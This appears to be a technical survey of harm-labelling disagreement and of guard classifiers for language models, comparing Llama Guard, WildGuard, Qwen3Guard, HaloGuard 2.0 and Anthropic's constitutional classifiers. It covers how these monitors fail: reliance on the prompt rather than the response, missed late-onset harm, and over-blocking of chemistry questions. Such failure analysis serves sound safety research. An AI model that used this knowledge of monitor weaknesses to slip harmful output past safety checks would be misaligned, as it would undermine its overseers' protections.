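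To measure the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority vote, counting a score above 50 as harmful. They compared draws from all raters with draws from the half with lower ratios and the half with higher ones. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes.

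These total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure of 18.6% is probably their sum. The full pool's vote share lies between those of its halves, so at most one half can differ from it on any prompt. If the headline figure is the sum, it is the share of prompts on which the halves disagree with each other, and filtering alone changes about 11%.

Some of the 17 flips have nothing to do with inconsistency, because any filter would flip some labels. If the share of raters calling a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, removing a random half of the raters would flip about 6 of the 150 labels. The real number would be higher because PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts.

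The ratio is also a poor way to choose which raters to remove. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation in the ratio that personal traits don't explain, while differences between themes account for about half. Most of the evidence suggests that this filter removes people with a more permissive or more finely graded view of harm. It may also remove some noise, but the flipped labels don't show that it does.

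Repeated items would be a better test of whether annotators are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Strict and permissive annotators can both pass by rating the repeated items consistently. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators improves the resulting reward model.

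Simple quality checks can exclude raters who hold a particular view. The raters DICES removed included some who finished suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. Speed is weak evidence of a person's opinions, but the same-label check would exclude someone who sincerely considered all 350 conversations safe.

### Training that keeps the disagreement

Developers can also keep all the votes and change what the classifier learns from them. Suppose five raters grade the harm in a response from 0 to 4, and a grade of 3 or more counts as a vote for "harmful". If their grades are 4, 4, 3, 0 and 0, three of the five vote "harmful".

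| Method | What the classifier learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Majority label | harmful |
| Soft label | a 0.6 probability of "harmful" |
| One output per annotator | harmful, harmful, harmful, safe, safe |
| Distribution of scores | 40% on grade 0, 20% on grade 3, 40% on grade 4 |

A soft label sets the target probability to the share of annotators' votes. Wang and colleagues also softened labels on Anthropic's data, but they based the probabilities on reward models' score gaps. If a label gets three of five votes, its target is 0.6, and a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.98, compared with 0.11 under the majority label. Developers get the same result by using each of the five votes as a separate training example, because the five losses average to the soft-label loss.

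Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on separate votes in this way and compared them with models trained on majority labels. They also tested whether each model could identify the diverging pairs, treating a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the gap is smaller for a randomly chosen diverging pair than for a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

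| Training | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance of the reward | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over five ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Keeping every vote made the models less confident but did not improve their accuracy or help them find pairs on which annotators diverged. A single probability near one half, like an even split of votes, can mean either that annotators are divided or that they have no strong preference.

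A classifier with one output per annotator has a shared network and a separate linear head for each person. In the example, the five heads might return 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A developer can count these as three votes to two, or give more weight to raters with relevant experience, such as disabled raters for a response about disability. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in which this design improved results on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. The gain from personal examples in PluriHarms also suggests that modelling individual annotators helps, although GPT-4.1 read those examples in its prompt and had no separate heads. The design needs many labels from each person, and a new annotator has no trained head.

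Predicting the distribution of scores distinguishes responses that have the same average. The harm grades 4, 4, 3, 0 and 0 average 2.2, and so do 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, but only the first set shows a serious dispute. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability of each of the five ratings. They multiplied the probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings to measure how divisive a response is. For the harm grades above, this gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the first set and zero for the second.

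Their other model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. The difference between two rewards follows a bell curve, which the researchers divide into regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. If Response A's mean is one point higher than Response B's, the model predicts that about 0.1% of annotators will prefer B when the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, and 23% when it is 2. Training adjusts the means and variances until these shares match the recorded votes.

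These models were better at detecting disagreement but no more accurate, since differences of a point or two are within the margin of error on 500 test pairs. Their AUROC for detecting disagreement, 0.58 to 0.65, is still weak, but it can be enough to find the most extreme cases. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, 21 of the 50 most divisive had both compliant responses and refusals, and the judge always preferred the compliant response.

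A filter must allow or block each response, but a graded score lets the developer decide how many objections justify blocking it. A graded score also fits people's judgements better. Li and colleagues compared human scores with the output of WildGuard, a guard model, and found an average error of 40.3 points for its yes-or-no label and 36.4 for its probability. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose safety depends on the policy or the setting.

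## Guard models compared on response harmfulness

Guard model developers and the people who build test sets often define harm differently, so a guard can lose points for correctly applying its own definition. This problem affects every guard model, and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is one way to address it.

### How developers train guard models

Guard models usually follow the design of Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned on conversations labelled by annotators. Its input is a list of harm categories, with a guideline for each, followed by the conversation. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with codes for the categories that the text violates. During training, Meta randomly removed categories from the list, which should discourage the model from memorising them. The most widely tested version of Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion.

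WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Predicting refusals helps because a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same prompt but need opposite labels. WildGuard's definition of harm comes entirely from its training labels, because its input doesn't include a policy that a developer could edit.

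*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) introduces a guard with only 0.8 billion parameters and lists the training data behind these and other guards. WildGuard's data combines collected and synthetic conversations, as does the data for Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard's data has more than 1.19 million examples, 58.8% of them responses. Google trained ShieldGemma on synthetic data alone. For HaloGuard 2.0, the developers started from a written policy and had language models generate responses on both sides of its boundaries.

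With OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard, by contrast, the developer who deploys the model writes a policy and supplies it with each conversation. The model reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. A bank and a games company can use the same model with different rules, and either can change its rules without retraining.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Most test sets have only two labels, so an evaluator has to convert "controversial" to safe or unsafe. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Switching from strict to loose can only remove flags, so recall falls or stays the same, while precision usually rises.

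*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes on prompts and on responses. The table shows F1 as a percentage, averaged across test sets with more weight on larger sets.

| Qwen3Guard | Responses, strict | Responses, loose | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 79.2 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 80.7 |
| 4 billion | 81.1 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| 8 billion | 81.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 83.7 |

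Qwen3Guard scores one to two points higher on responses in strict mode, and about seven points higher on prompts in loose mode. The guard's ability is the same in both modes, so the difference comes from how each test set labels borderline cases. The prompt sets apparently label more of them safe. A developer who used strict mode when comparing guards on prompts would get a score for Qwen3Guard well below its best, though switching modes requires no retraining.

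### Scores on six test sets

Six sets of labelled responses appear in most comparisons. HarmBench has responses to plainly harmful requests. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails come from the Peking University group that labelled helpfulness and harmfulness separately. XSTest has responses to prompts, most of which sound dangerous but are harmless. Aegis 2.0 uses Nvidia's harm categories, and WildGuardTest mixes ordinary conversations with attempts to trick the model.

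Lenin and colleagues compiled the F1 scores below. They measured only HaloGuard 2.0 themselves and took the other scores from reports by two other developers. The Qwen3Guard scores are for its strict mode. The last row shows the F1 of a guard that flags every response, calculated from the share of unsafe responses in each set.

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
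|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
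| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Flag everything | none | 66.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 29.8 | 65.3 | 28.6 | 55.7 |

The comparison by Liu and colleagues gives almost the same order. Their weighted averages on responses are 64.4 for Llama Guard 4, 65.1 for Llama Guard 3 and 77.9 for WildGuard, followed by the three sizes of Qwen3Guard. The Llama Guard averages are lower than in the table because SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, where these guards do badly, are large sets and so get more weight.

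HaloGuard 2.0's scores deserve more caution than the others. Its developers studied an earlier version's errors on these six test sets and generated new training responses to correct them, so the training targeted these tests even though they screened out copies of the test items. They also chose the guard's thresholds on the test sets, but this mattered little. When they chose thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other, the average was 83.3.

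On SafeRLHF, every guard in the table except HaloGuard 2.0 has a lower F1 than the 71.1 a classifier would get by flagging every response. This assumes that the other developers used a version of the test with the same share of unsafe responses, about 55%. The guards are still far more useful than a rule that blocks every response. But an F1 of 70 is poor on SafeRLHF, where more than half the responses are unsafe, and quite good on WildGuardTest, where only 17% are.

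### Why larger guards are barely better

Qwen3Guard improves by 2.3 points from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters but does not improve from 4 to 8 billion. Its streaming version, which scores a response token by token, averages 78.8, 81.0 and 80.4 at the same three sizes. ShieldGemma improves by about three points from 9 to 27 billion parameters, but even the larger version is the weakest guard in the table. Llama Guard 4 is larger than Llama Guard 3 and scores slightly lower, though Meta also changed other things between the two versions.

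Very small models can do well with a suitable design. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a guard with 0.3 billion parameters on WildGuard's training data. Most guards are language models that process text from left to right and then generate a label. GLiGuard is an encoder, so each token can draw on the whole text, and it scores all the possible labels at once. Compared with six guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters, it had the second-best average F1 on four sets of responses and up to 17 times lower latency.

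This agrees with findings for reward models, where size helped most with judging correctness and hardly at all with safety. Recognising instructions for a crime usually takes little knowledge beyond what a small language model has. Size could still matter for specialised harms, such as a chemistry procedure with one crucial step, but general test sets contain too few such cases to change an average score much.

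### Why the test set matters so much

Llama Guard 3 scores 84.5 on HarmBench and 45.2 on SafeRLHF. This 39-point difference is larger than the difference between the best and worst guard models on HarmBench, which is 34 points.

Llama Guard 3's low F1 of 45.2 on SafeRLHF comes mostly from classifying unsafe responses as safe. If every response it flagged was labeled unsafe, it caught 29% of the unsafe responses. If its flags were no better than random, it caught 38%. In either case, it missed more than 60% of the responses that SafeRLHF labels unsafe.

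*CourtGuard* contradicts this pattern, reporting an F1 of 88 for Llama Guard 3 on 180 responses from SafeRLHF and 77 on 210 from HarmBench. The SafeRLHF sample is too large for chance to explain the difference between 45 and 88. *CourtGuard* selected the responses to balance the classes and gave the guard each prompt and response as a single block of text, so either the selection or the format could be responsible. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports figures closer to those in the table. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter version that also reads images, scores 80.9 on HarmBench and 41.7 on SafeRLHF.

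Different definitions of harm are the most likely explanation for much of the gap. HarmBench starts from requests that nearly any policy would call harmful. The Peking University group labeled a response unsafe if it posed a risk in any of the group's many categories. In CourtGuard's tests, ShieldGemma checked for only four kinds of harm: dangerous content, hate, sexual content and harassment. HaloGuard 2.0's policy treats a rude or insulting response as safe if it gives no practical help with causing harm, while a policy with a harassment category would flag it.

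CourtGuard shows how a label can flip when the policy changes. In its system, one language model argues that a response is unsafe, another defends the response, and a third judges the debate. All three see passages from a written policy. CourtGuard describes two responses that are labeled safe in the JailJudge test set but that the paper considers unsafe under a policy from the industry consortium MLCommons.

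One response explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. It violates the policy, which forbids false information presented as fact, especially where it may harm the public, but an annotator looking for crime or violence could easily have passed it. In the other example, a user asks for a fake news article that will cause panic, and the response cheerfully agrees to help, though the part the researchers quote contains no article. MLCommons counts encouraging a crime as a violation, so the response is unsafe, but it would probably be safe under a policy that prohibits only usable help. The researchers call both labels mistakes, although the second looks more like a difference in definition. Two examples also can't show how often labels flip.

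Their experiment with different policies measures the effect more directly. They ran the same debate with the same language models and changed only the policy text, first using the MLCommons policy alone and then adding OpenAI's usage policies. Accuracy rose by between 0.9 and 5.2 points in all eight comparisons, which covered two language models and four test sets. These gains are far smaller than the 39-point gap, but the two policies overlap heavily, and the system could interpret either one flexibly, unlike a guard that has learned one narrow definition from its training labels.

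### What rechecking the labels found

Some apparent errors by guards are errors in the test labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 made on the test sets and judged each against their own policy:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The guard was wrong | 66.6% |
| The test label was wrong | 19.4% |
| The test set and the guard had different policies | 18.1% |

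The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. If the 3,107 errors came from all 12,347 responses in the six sets, the guard's predictions differed from 25% of the labels. Counting only the errors that the developers blamed on the guard would reduce this to 17%.

The developers had an interest in that result, because every error they attributed to a label or a policy made their guard look better. Their method also favored the guard, because they reviewed only the cases where it disagreed with the label. If a label was wrong and the guard made the same mistake, the case counted as correct. The guard's true error rate could therefore be higher than 17%, even if the developers judged every disputed case fairly. Reviewers who didn't know which verdict came from the guard would give a more reliable estimate.

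In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine safety datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuard's data and Aegis 2.0. Their dataset, GuardZoo, replaces the nine sets of definitions with one list of 15 categories. It covers prompts, conversations and the actions of AI agents as well as single responses.

Three language models from different companies first labelled every item. The researchers accepted the label when all three agreed on both safety and categories, which settled 20,133 items. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38% of the dataset, though Mo and colleagues call the whole dataset human-annotated. That 38% overstates how often the models disagreed about safety, because they could agree that an item was unsafe and still choose different categories. The relabelling therefore doesn't measure how many original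 labels were wrong.

GuardZoo is more informative about what happens when guards learn the definition they will be tested on. Mo and colleagues measured each guard's accuracy as released and again after fine-tuning it on part of GuardZoo.

| Guard model | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 70.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 66.5% | 87.4% |
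| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 63.7% | 88.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the guards' scores span 32 points. Afterwards they span less than two, across models from three families with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. So most of the original differences came from what the guards had learned to classify as harmful, or from unfamiliar kinds of input, and few came from a lack of capacity.

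A shared definition of harm still doesn't ensure that a guard works well on new datasets. The researchers kept two of the nine sources out of training and tested some of the fine-tuned guards on them. The labels followed the same 15 categories, but F1 fell from 91.3 to 36.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and from 90.5 to 66.1 for Llama Guard 3. Unsafe items were rarer in the new sources, which lowers F1 by itself. Judging by the published accuracies and F1 scores, between 15% and 24% of the items were unsafe, and Qwen3Guard found at most about a third of them. Their rarity doesn't explain so many misses. The guards had also learned what harm looked like in particular datasets, and part of that knowledge didn't carry over.

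People can agree quite well on whether a response is harmful when they share a written policy. In CourtGuard, three annotators used the MLCommons policy to label 850 responses, most of them to attempts at tricking a chat model. The average kappa across nine groups of responses was 0.786, but that includes a kappa of 1 for two groups where it should be undefined, because other results imply that one contained only safe responses and the other only unsafe ones. Without those two groups, the average is 0.72. Agreement was lowest, at 0.48, for responses to attacks that hint at the harmful request without stating it.

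### Guards that read the policy at use

GPT-OSS-Safeguard reached 91.9% accuracy on those 850 responses, compared with 81.1% across CourtGuard's eight other test sets. CourtGuard describes this as expected, since its prompt for the guard was based on the same MLCommons policy that the annotators used. Llama Guard 3, which used its own categories, reached 64.1%.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, report a harder test called DynaBench, in which each of 543 conversations comes with its own policy, written by people to be logically demanding. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 13.1, ShieldGemma 38.2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 66.4. Llama 3.1, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model that reads the policy as an instruction, scores 73.4. Removing categories at random during training evidently did not teach Llama Guard to follow unfamiliar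 ones. (These scores are not comparable with the earlier table. Jiang and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 95.0 on WildGuard's data, where the table has 69.5, so they probably calculated it differently.)

Jiang and colleagues turned the same 8-billion-parameter chat model into a reward model that reads a policy. They changed the policies in two ways while keeping real conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuard's data:

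- A language model wrote one new category that the response violated and another that permitted it. Adding the first to the policy changed a safe response's label to unsafe.
- A language model rewrote a category in stricter and more lenient versions. The reward model learned to give the same response a safer score under the lenient version.

The second change creates preference pairs that share a response but differ in policy, so it required no new human labels. The model scored 75.8 on DynaBench, just above the score of the chat model it started from.

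The model does not follow policies perfectly. On BeaverTails responses that violated one category, it flagged 84% when the policy included that category. It still flagged 72% after the researchers deleted the category, and 14% after they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. The model seems to apply a general notion of harm when the policy doesn't mention a topic, so a developer who wants to allow something has to explicitly allow it in the policy.

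Like the BeaverTails cost model, a guard can classify responses well but rank them poorly. Llama Guard 3 identified the safer response in only 59% of SafeRLHF pairs, compared with 76% for the model from Jiang and colleagues, which had trained on other pairs from that dataset. Filtering requires only classification, but using a guard's score as a training reward also requires good ranking.

Supplying a policy helps only if the underlying model can interpret it correctly. CourtGuard replaced the harm policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested models on 100 edits. GPT-OSS-Safeguard classified 90% correctly, compared with 86% for the general model OpenAI built it from. A difference of four edits is too small to show that the extra safety training helped with a new kind of policy.

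### Whether written reasoning helps

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner, the best-known example, writes about 270 tokens per conversation. Liu and colleagues compared it with guards that answer directly and with REALGUARD, their own design, which replaces written reasoning with a few steps in which the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input.

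| Guard model | Reasoning | Response F1 | Time to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | written before the verdict | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD, 8 billion | about two hidden steps | 81.6 | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict | none | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| ThinkGuard, 8 billion | written after the verdict | 79.5 | 38 ms |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | none | 77.9 | 74 ms |

Qwen3Guard performs as well at classifying responses without reasoning as GuardReasoner does with it, and takes less than a tenth of the time. REALGUARD was slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner at all three sizes tested, but Liu and colleagues built it from GuardReasoner, which had already been trained on written explanations. The result suggests that a guard doesn't need to write out its reasoning when classifying, but leaves open whether explanations help in training.

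Na's comparison removes the explanations from training as well. ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that reads text and images, was trained on the same examples as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard, but only on their labels. Its F1 on responses was 77.3, compared with 76.6 for the reasoning guard, and it was about 150 times faster. The two guards started from different language models, so the small difference in F1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na also cites an earlier study of text guards in which removing only the reasoning, with the same starting model, left accuracy unchanged.

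The reasoning guard scored higher on prompts, 78.7 to ResponseGuard's 75.9. Most of that lead came from image-only items, and the two were within a point of each other on text prompts. Na argues that a harmful response usually contains explicit evidence of harm, while judging a prompt may require inferring the user's intent.

Na had the reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning for the same items to test whether the reasoning affected the verdict. The verdict changed on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of image items. Na takes this as a sign that the guard mostly decides first and justifies the decision afterwards. But a guard that based its verdicts on sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time, so this test can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would insert reasoning that argues for the opposite verdict and measure how often the guard follows it.

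Reasoning seems more useful for a general model that hasn't been trained as a guard. In CourtGuard's tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 62% accurate with a simple judging prompt and 85% accurate with one that asked for reasoning. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the model often failed to give a usable answer with the simple one, so reasoning accounts for only part of the gain. CourtGuard's full two-round debate was 85.5% accurate across 1,785 items, compared with 84.0% for WildGuard, which writes only a short verdict.

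## Classifiers that judge the prompt instead of the response

A guard classifier that reads both the prompt and the response can score well while making little use of the response. Harmful responses mostly follow harmful requests, so recognising the requests is enough to get many of the labels right. This prompt shortcut leads a guard to block refusals and educational answers because of the questions that prompted them. HaloGuard 2.0's developers measured the shortcut in detail. They generated their training labels from a written policy, as Anthropic did for its own guards.

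### Labels generated from a written policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guards for Anthropic's Claude models without asking annotators to judge each response. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about restricted and permitted content. One version, on chemical weapons, restricts topics such as acquiring certain listed chemicals and permits others, such as common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also permits harmful content unrelated to chemistry, such as hacking, because this guard is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

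Language models then turn the rules into training data:

1. A model trained only to be helpful writes prompts for every category in the policy.
2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless responses to each prompt.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals.
4. Translations and paraphrases multiply the examples while keeping their labels.

A developer who changes the policy can generate new data without retraining annotators. This also avoids disagreements between annotators over the labels. However, the developer alone decides where the boundary lies, and the generating model makes errors. Sharma and colleagues left one batch of generated data out of a later guard's training data because its "benign" examples were so close to the restricted categories that they added noise.

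The permitted half of the policy matters as much as the restricted half. Adding examples generated from the permitted half improved the guard's robustness to attacks by over 40%. The guards also did better when trained from a pretrained model instead of a finished chat model, probably because the chat model had already learned a different definition of harm.

Anthropic's first system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier never saw the prompt, so it could not use the prompt as a shortcut, but it also could not judge a response whose meaning depends on the question, such as "Yes, every night". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

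### What Anthropic's guards cost

An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public website. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs.

Refusals were much more common on topics close to the restricted subject. The guard blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations on top of those Claude itself refused. It also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them to a limited understanding of technical content.

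Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own version of the first system:

| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

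The linear probe in the last design takes as input the hidden states that Claude already computes while writing its response, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refuses fewer than 1% of those exchanges.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares the new rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. The table gives a fairer comparison, from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third. This is still approximate, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. The reduction in compute overhead is much clearer, from 23.7% to about 1%.

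### Scoring a response before it is finished

Both generations of Anthropic's guards score a response while Claude is writing it, but each training label covers the finished text. Sharma and colleagues trained their response classifier to predict the final label at every token. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5.

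Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in the probe by giving more weight to tokens with high scores. Let z_t be the score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and let y be the label for the whole exchange:

loss = sum over t of w_t × cross-entropy(y, sigmoid(z_t))

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. Suppose a response has scores of −3, −3 and 3 at three positions. If its label is "unsafe", the plain average loss is 2.05, nearly all of it from the two low scores. The weighted loss is only 0.06, because the third position has 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless while adding very little to the loss. If the label is "safe", the weighted loss is 3.03, so one confident false alarm produces a large loss.

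This loss allows the probe's score to stay low until evidence of harm appears, but does not require it. If the prompt alone predicts the label, a high score from the first token also gives a low loss. The training data must therefore include both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, as Anthropic's does.

### How HaloGuard 2.0 learned the shortcut

Lenin and colleagues took their policy from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier guard that judges only prompts. The policy has 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the earlier project had generated harmless prompts on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the guard would learn to recognise intent instead of alarming words.

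For HaloGuard 2.0, several language models generated 478,532 responses to prompts from this collection. Models with ordinary safety training provided natural refusals and cautious answers, while models with reduced safety training provided harmful answers. About 30% of the responses were unsafe.

The guard has a linear head and gives a probability of "unsafe" at every response token. To train it, the developers needed a label for each token. A language model quoted the first passage that made each response unsafe. Tokens before that point got the label "safe", and all later ones got "unsafe". The loss is a weighted average:

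loss = (sum of w_t × cross-entropy(y_t, p_t)) / (sum of w_t)

Here y_t is the token's label and p_t is the predicted probability. The weight w_t is 5 for tokens within 16 tokens of the point where a response turns from safe to unsafe, and 1 for all other tokens. The extra weight should teach the guard when to stop a response. In use, the guard stops a response as soon as p_t reaches 0.975 for one token or 0.70 for two consecutive tokens.

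But only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm. The other 97.8% were labeled unsafe from the first token, even if that token was "Sure". At that point the guard has little information besides the prompt.

A rough calculation suggests that a classifier could lower its loss substantially by using the prompt alone. About 55% of the responses answered prompts from the harmful part of the policy. If all the unsafe responses were among them and every response counted equally, a classifier that knew only the overall share of unsafe responses would have an average loss of 0.61. One that also knew whether the prompt was harmful would have a loss of 0.38 without reading any of the response. Reading the response could lower the loss further, since many harmful prompts also had safe answers.

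### The matched-pair test

Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful one.

| What the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe response | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 45.8% |
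| Neither response | 40.4% |
| Only the safe response | 0% |

The developers argue that the zero in the last row is a sign that the guard judged the prompt, since a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. This argument is weak, because a guard that read every response perfectly would never get a pair backwards either. The 40.4% is also ambiguous. The guard had seen very few responses that turned harmful partway through, so unfamiliarity may explain why it missed late harm.

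The timing of the flags is better evidence that the guard judges the prompt. On the unsafe responses, it typically flagged them 40 tokens before the harm began. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms on the benchmarks came within the first three response tokens. That version's score at the first token was 0.59 for safe responses that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it didn't. One token of a response contains too little information to explain that gap, so most of the gap must come from the prompt.

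### Matched responses and averaged weights

The developers first tried to correct this by relabeling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding unsafe responses to match. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.

Lenin and colleagues then tried pairs in which the safe and unsafe responses came from different language models. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. They suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. A high score on matched pairs therefore doesn't prove that a guard can detect harm.

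In the final version, the same model wrote both responses in each pair, and the two are similar in vocabulary and length. The corpus has 106,043 responses, about half of them unsafe. Of the unsafe ones, 51.2% open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The developers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. An independent judge checked both labels in every pair.

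They fine-tuned a copy of the original guard on this corpus, then averaged the two models' weights. Earlier research had found that averaging models with a common starting point often works better than using either one. The table gives macro F1, the plain average over the six benchmarks. The two middle results come from an earlier round of the correction.

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Original guard | 72.8 |
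| Copy fine-tuned on the matched responses | 69.1 |
| New model trained on both corpora together | 70.7 |
| Average of the original guard and the fine-tuned copy | 83.6 |

The fine-tuned copy made fewer of the original guard's mistakes, but its scores were closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before. Averaging spread the scores out again and kept most of the correction.

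Averaging also reduced the ability to catch harm that starts late. In one earlier round, the fine-tuned copy alone caught 72.6% of these cases, compared with 47.6% for the average, although the copy's macro F1 was about five points lower. Lenin and colleagues do not report the released guard's results on the matched pairs, so it is unclear how much of the shortcut remains.

The benchmark results suggest that the correction reduced reliance on this shortcut. On WildGuardTest, where most responses are safe, the false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9% while the share of missed harm barely changed. Across all six benchmarks, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The developers credit the improvement mainly to fewer false positives, but their published rates imply that misses fell by even more, from about 1,810 to 1,170. Some of the drop in misses probably has little to do with the shortcut,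 since the new corpus also targeted subtle everyday harms such as property crime and invasions of privacy.

Training on matched responses also helped *AERIC* (2026), a monitor that reads a chat model's hidden states, but only a little. A component trained on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts raised its AUROC by between one and two points on each of two tests.

### How far the benchmarks shaped the correction

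The developers built the correction partly from errors on the same six benchmarks used to compute the score, so the 10.8-point gain combines a general improvement with a closer fit to those benchmarks.

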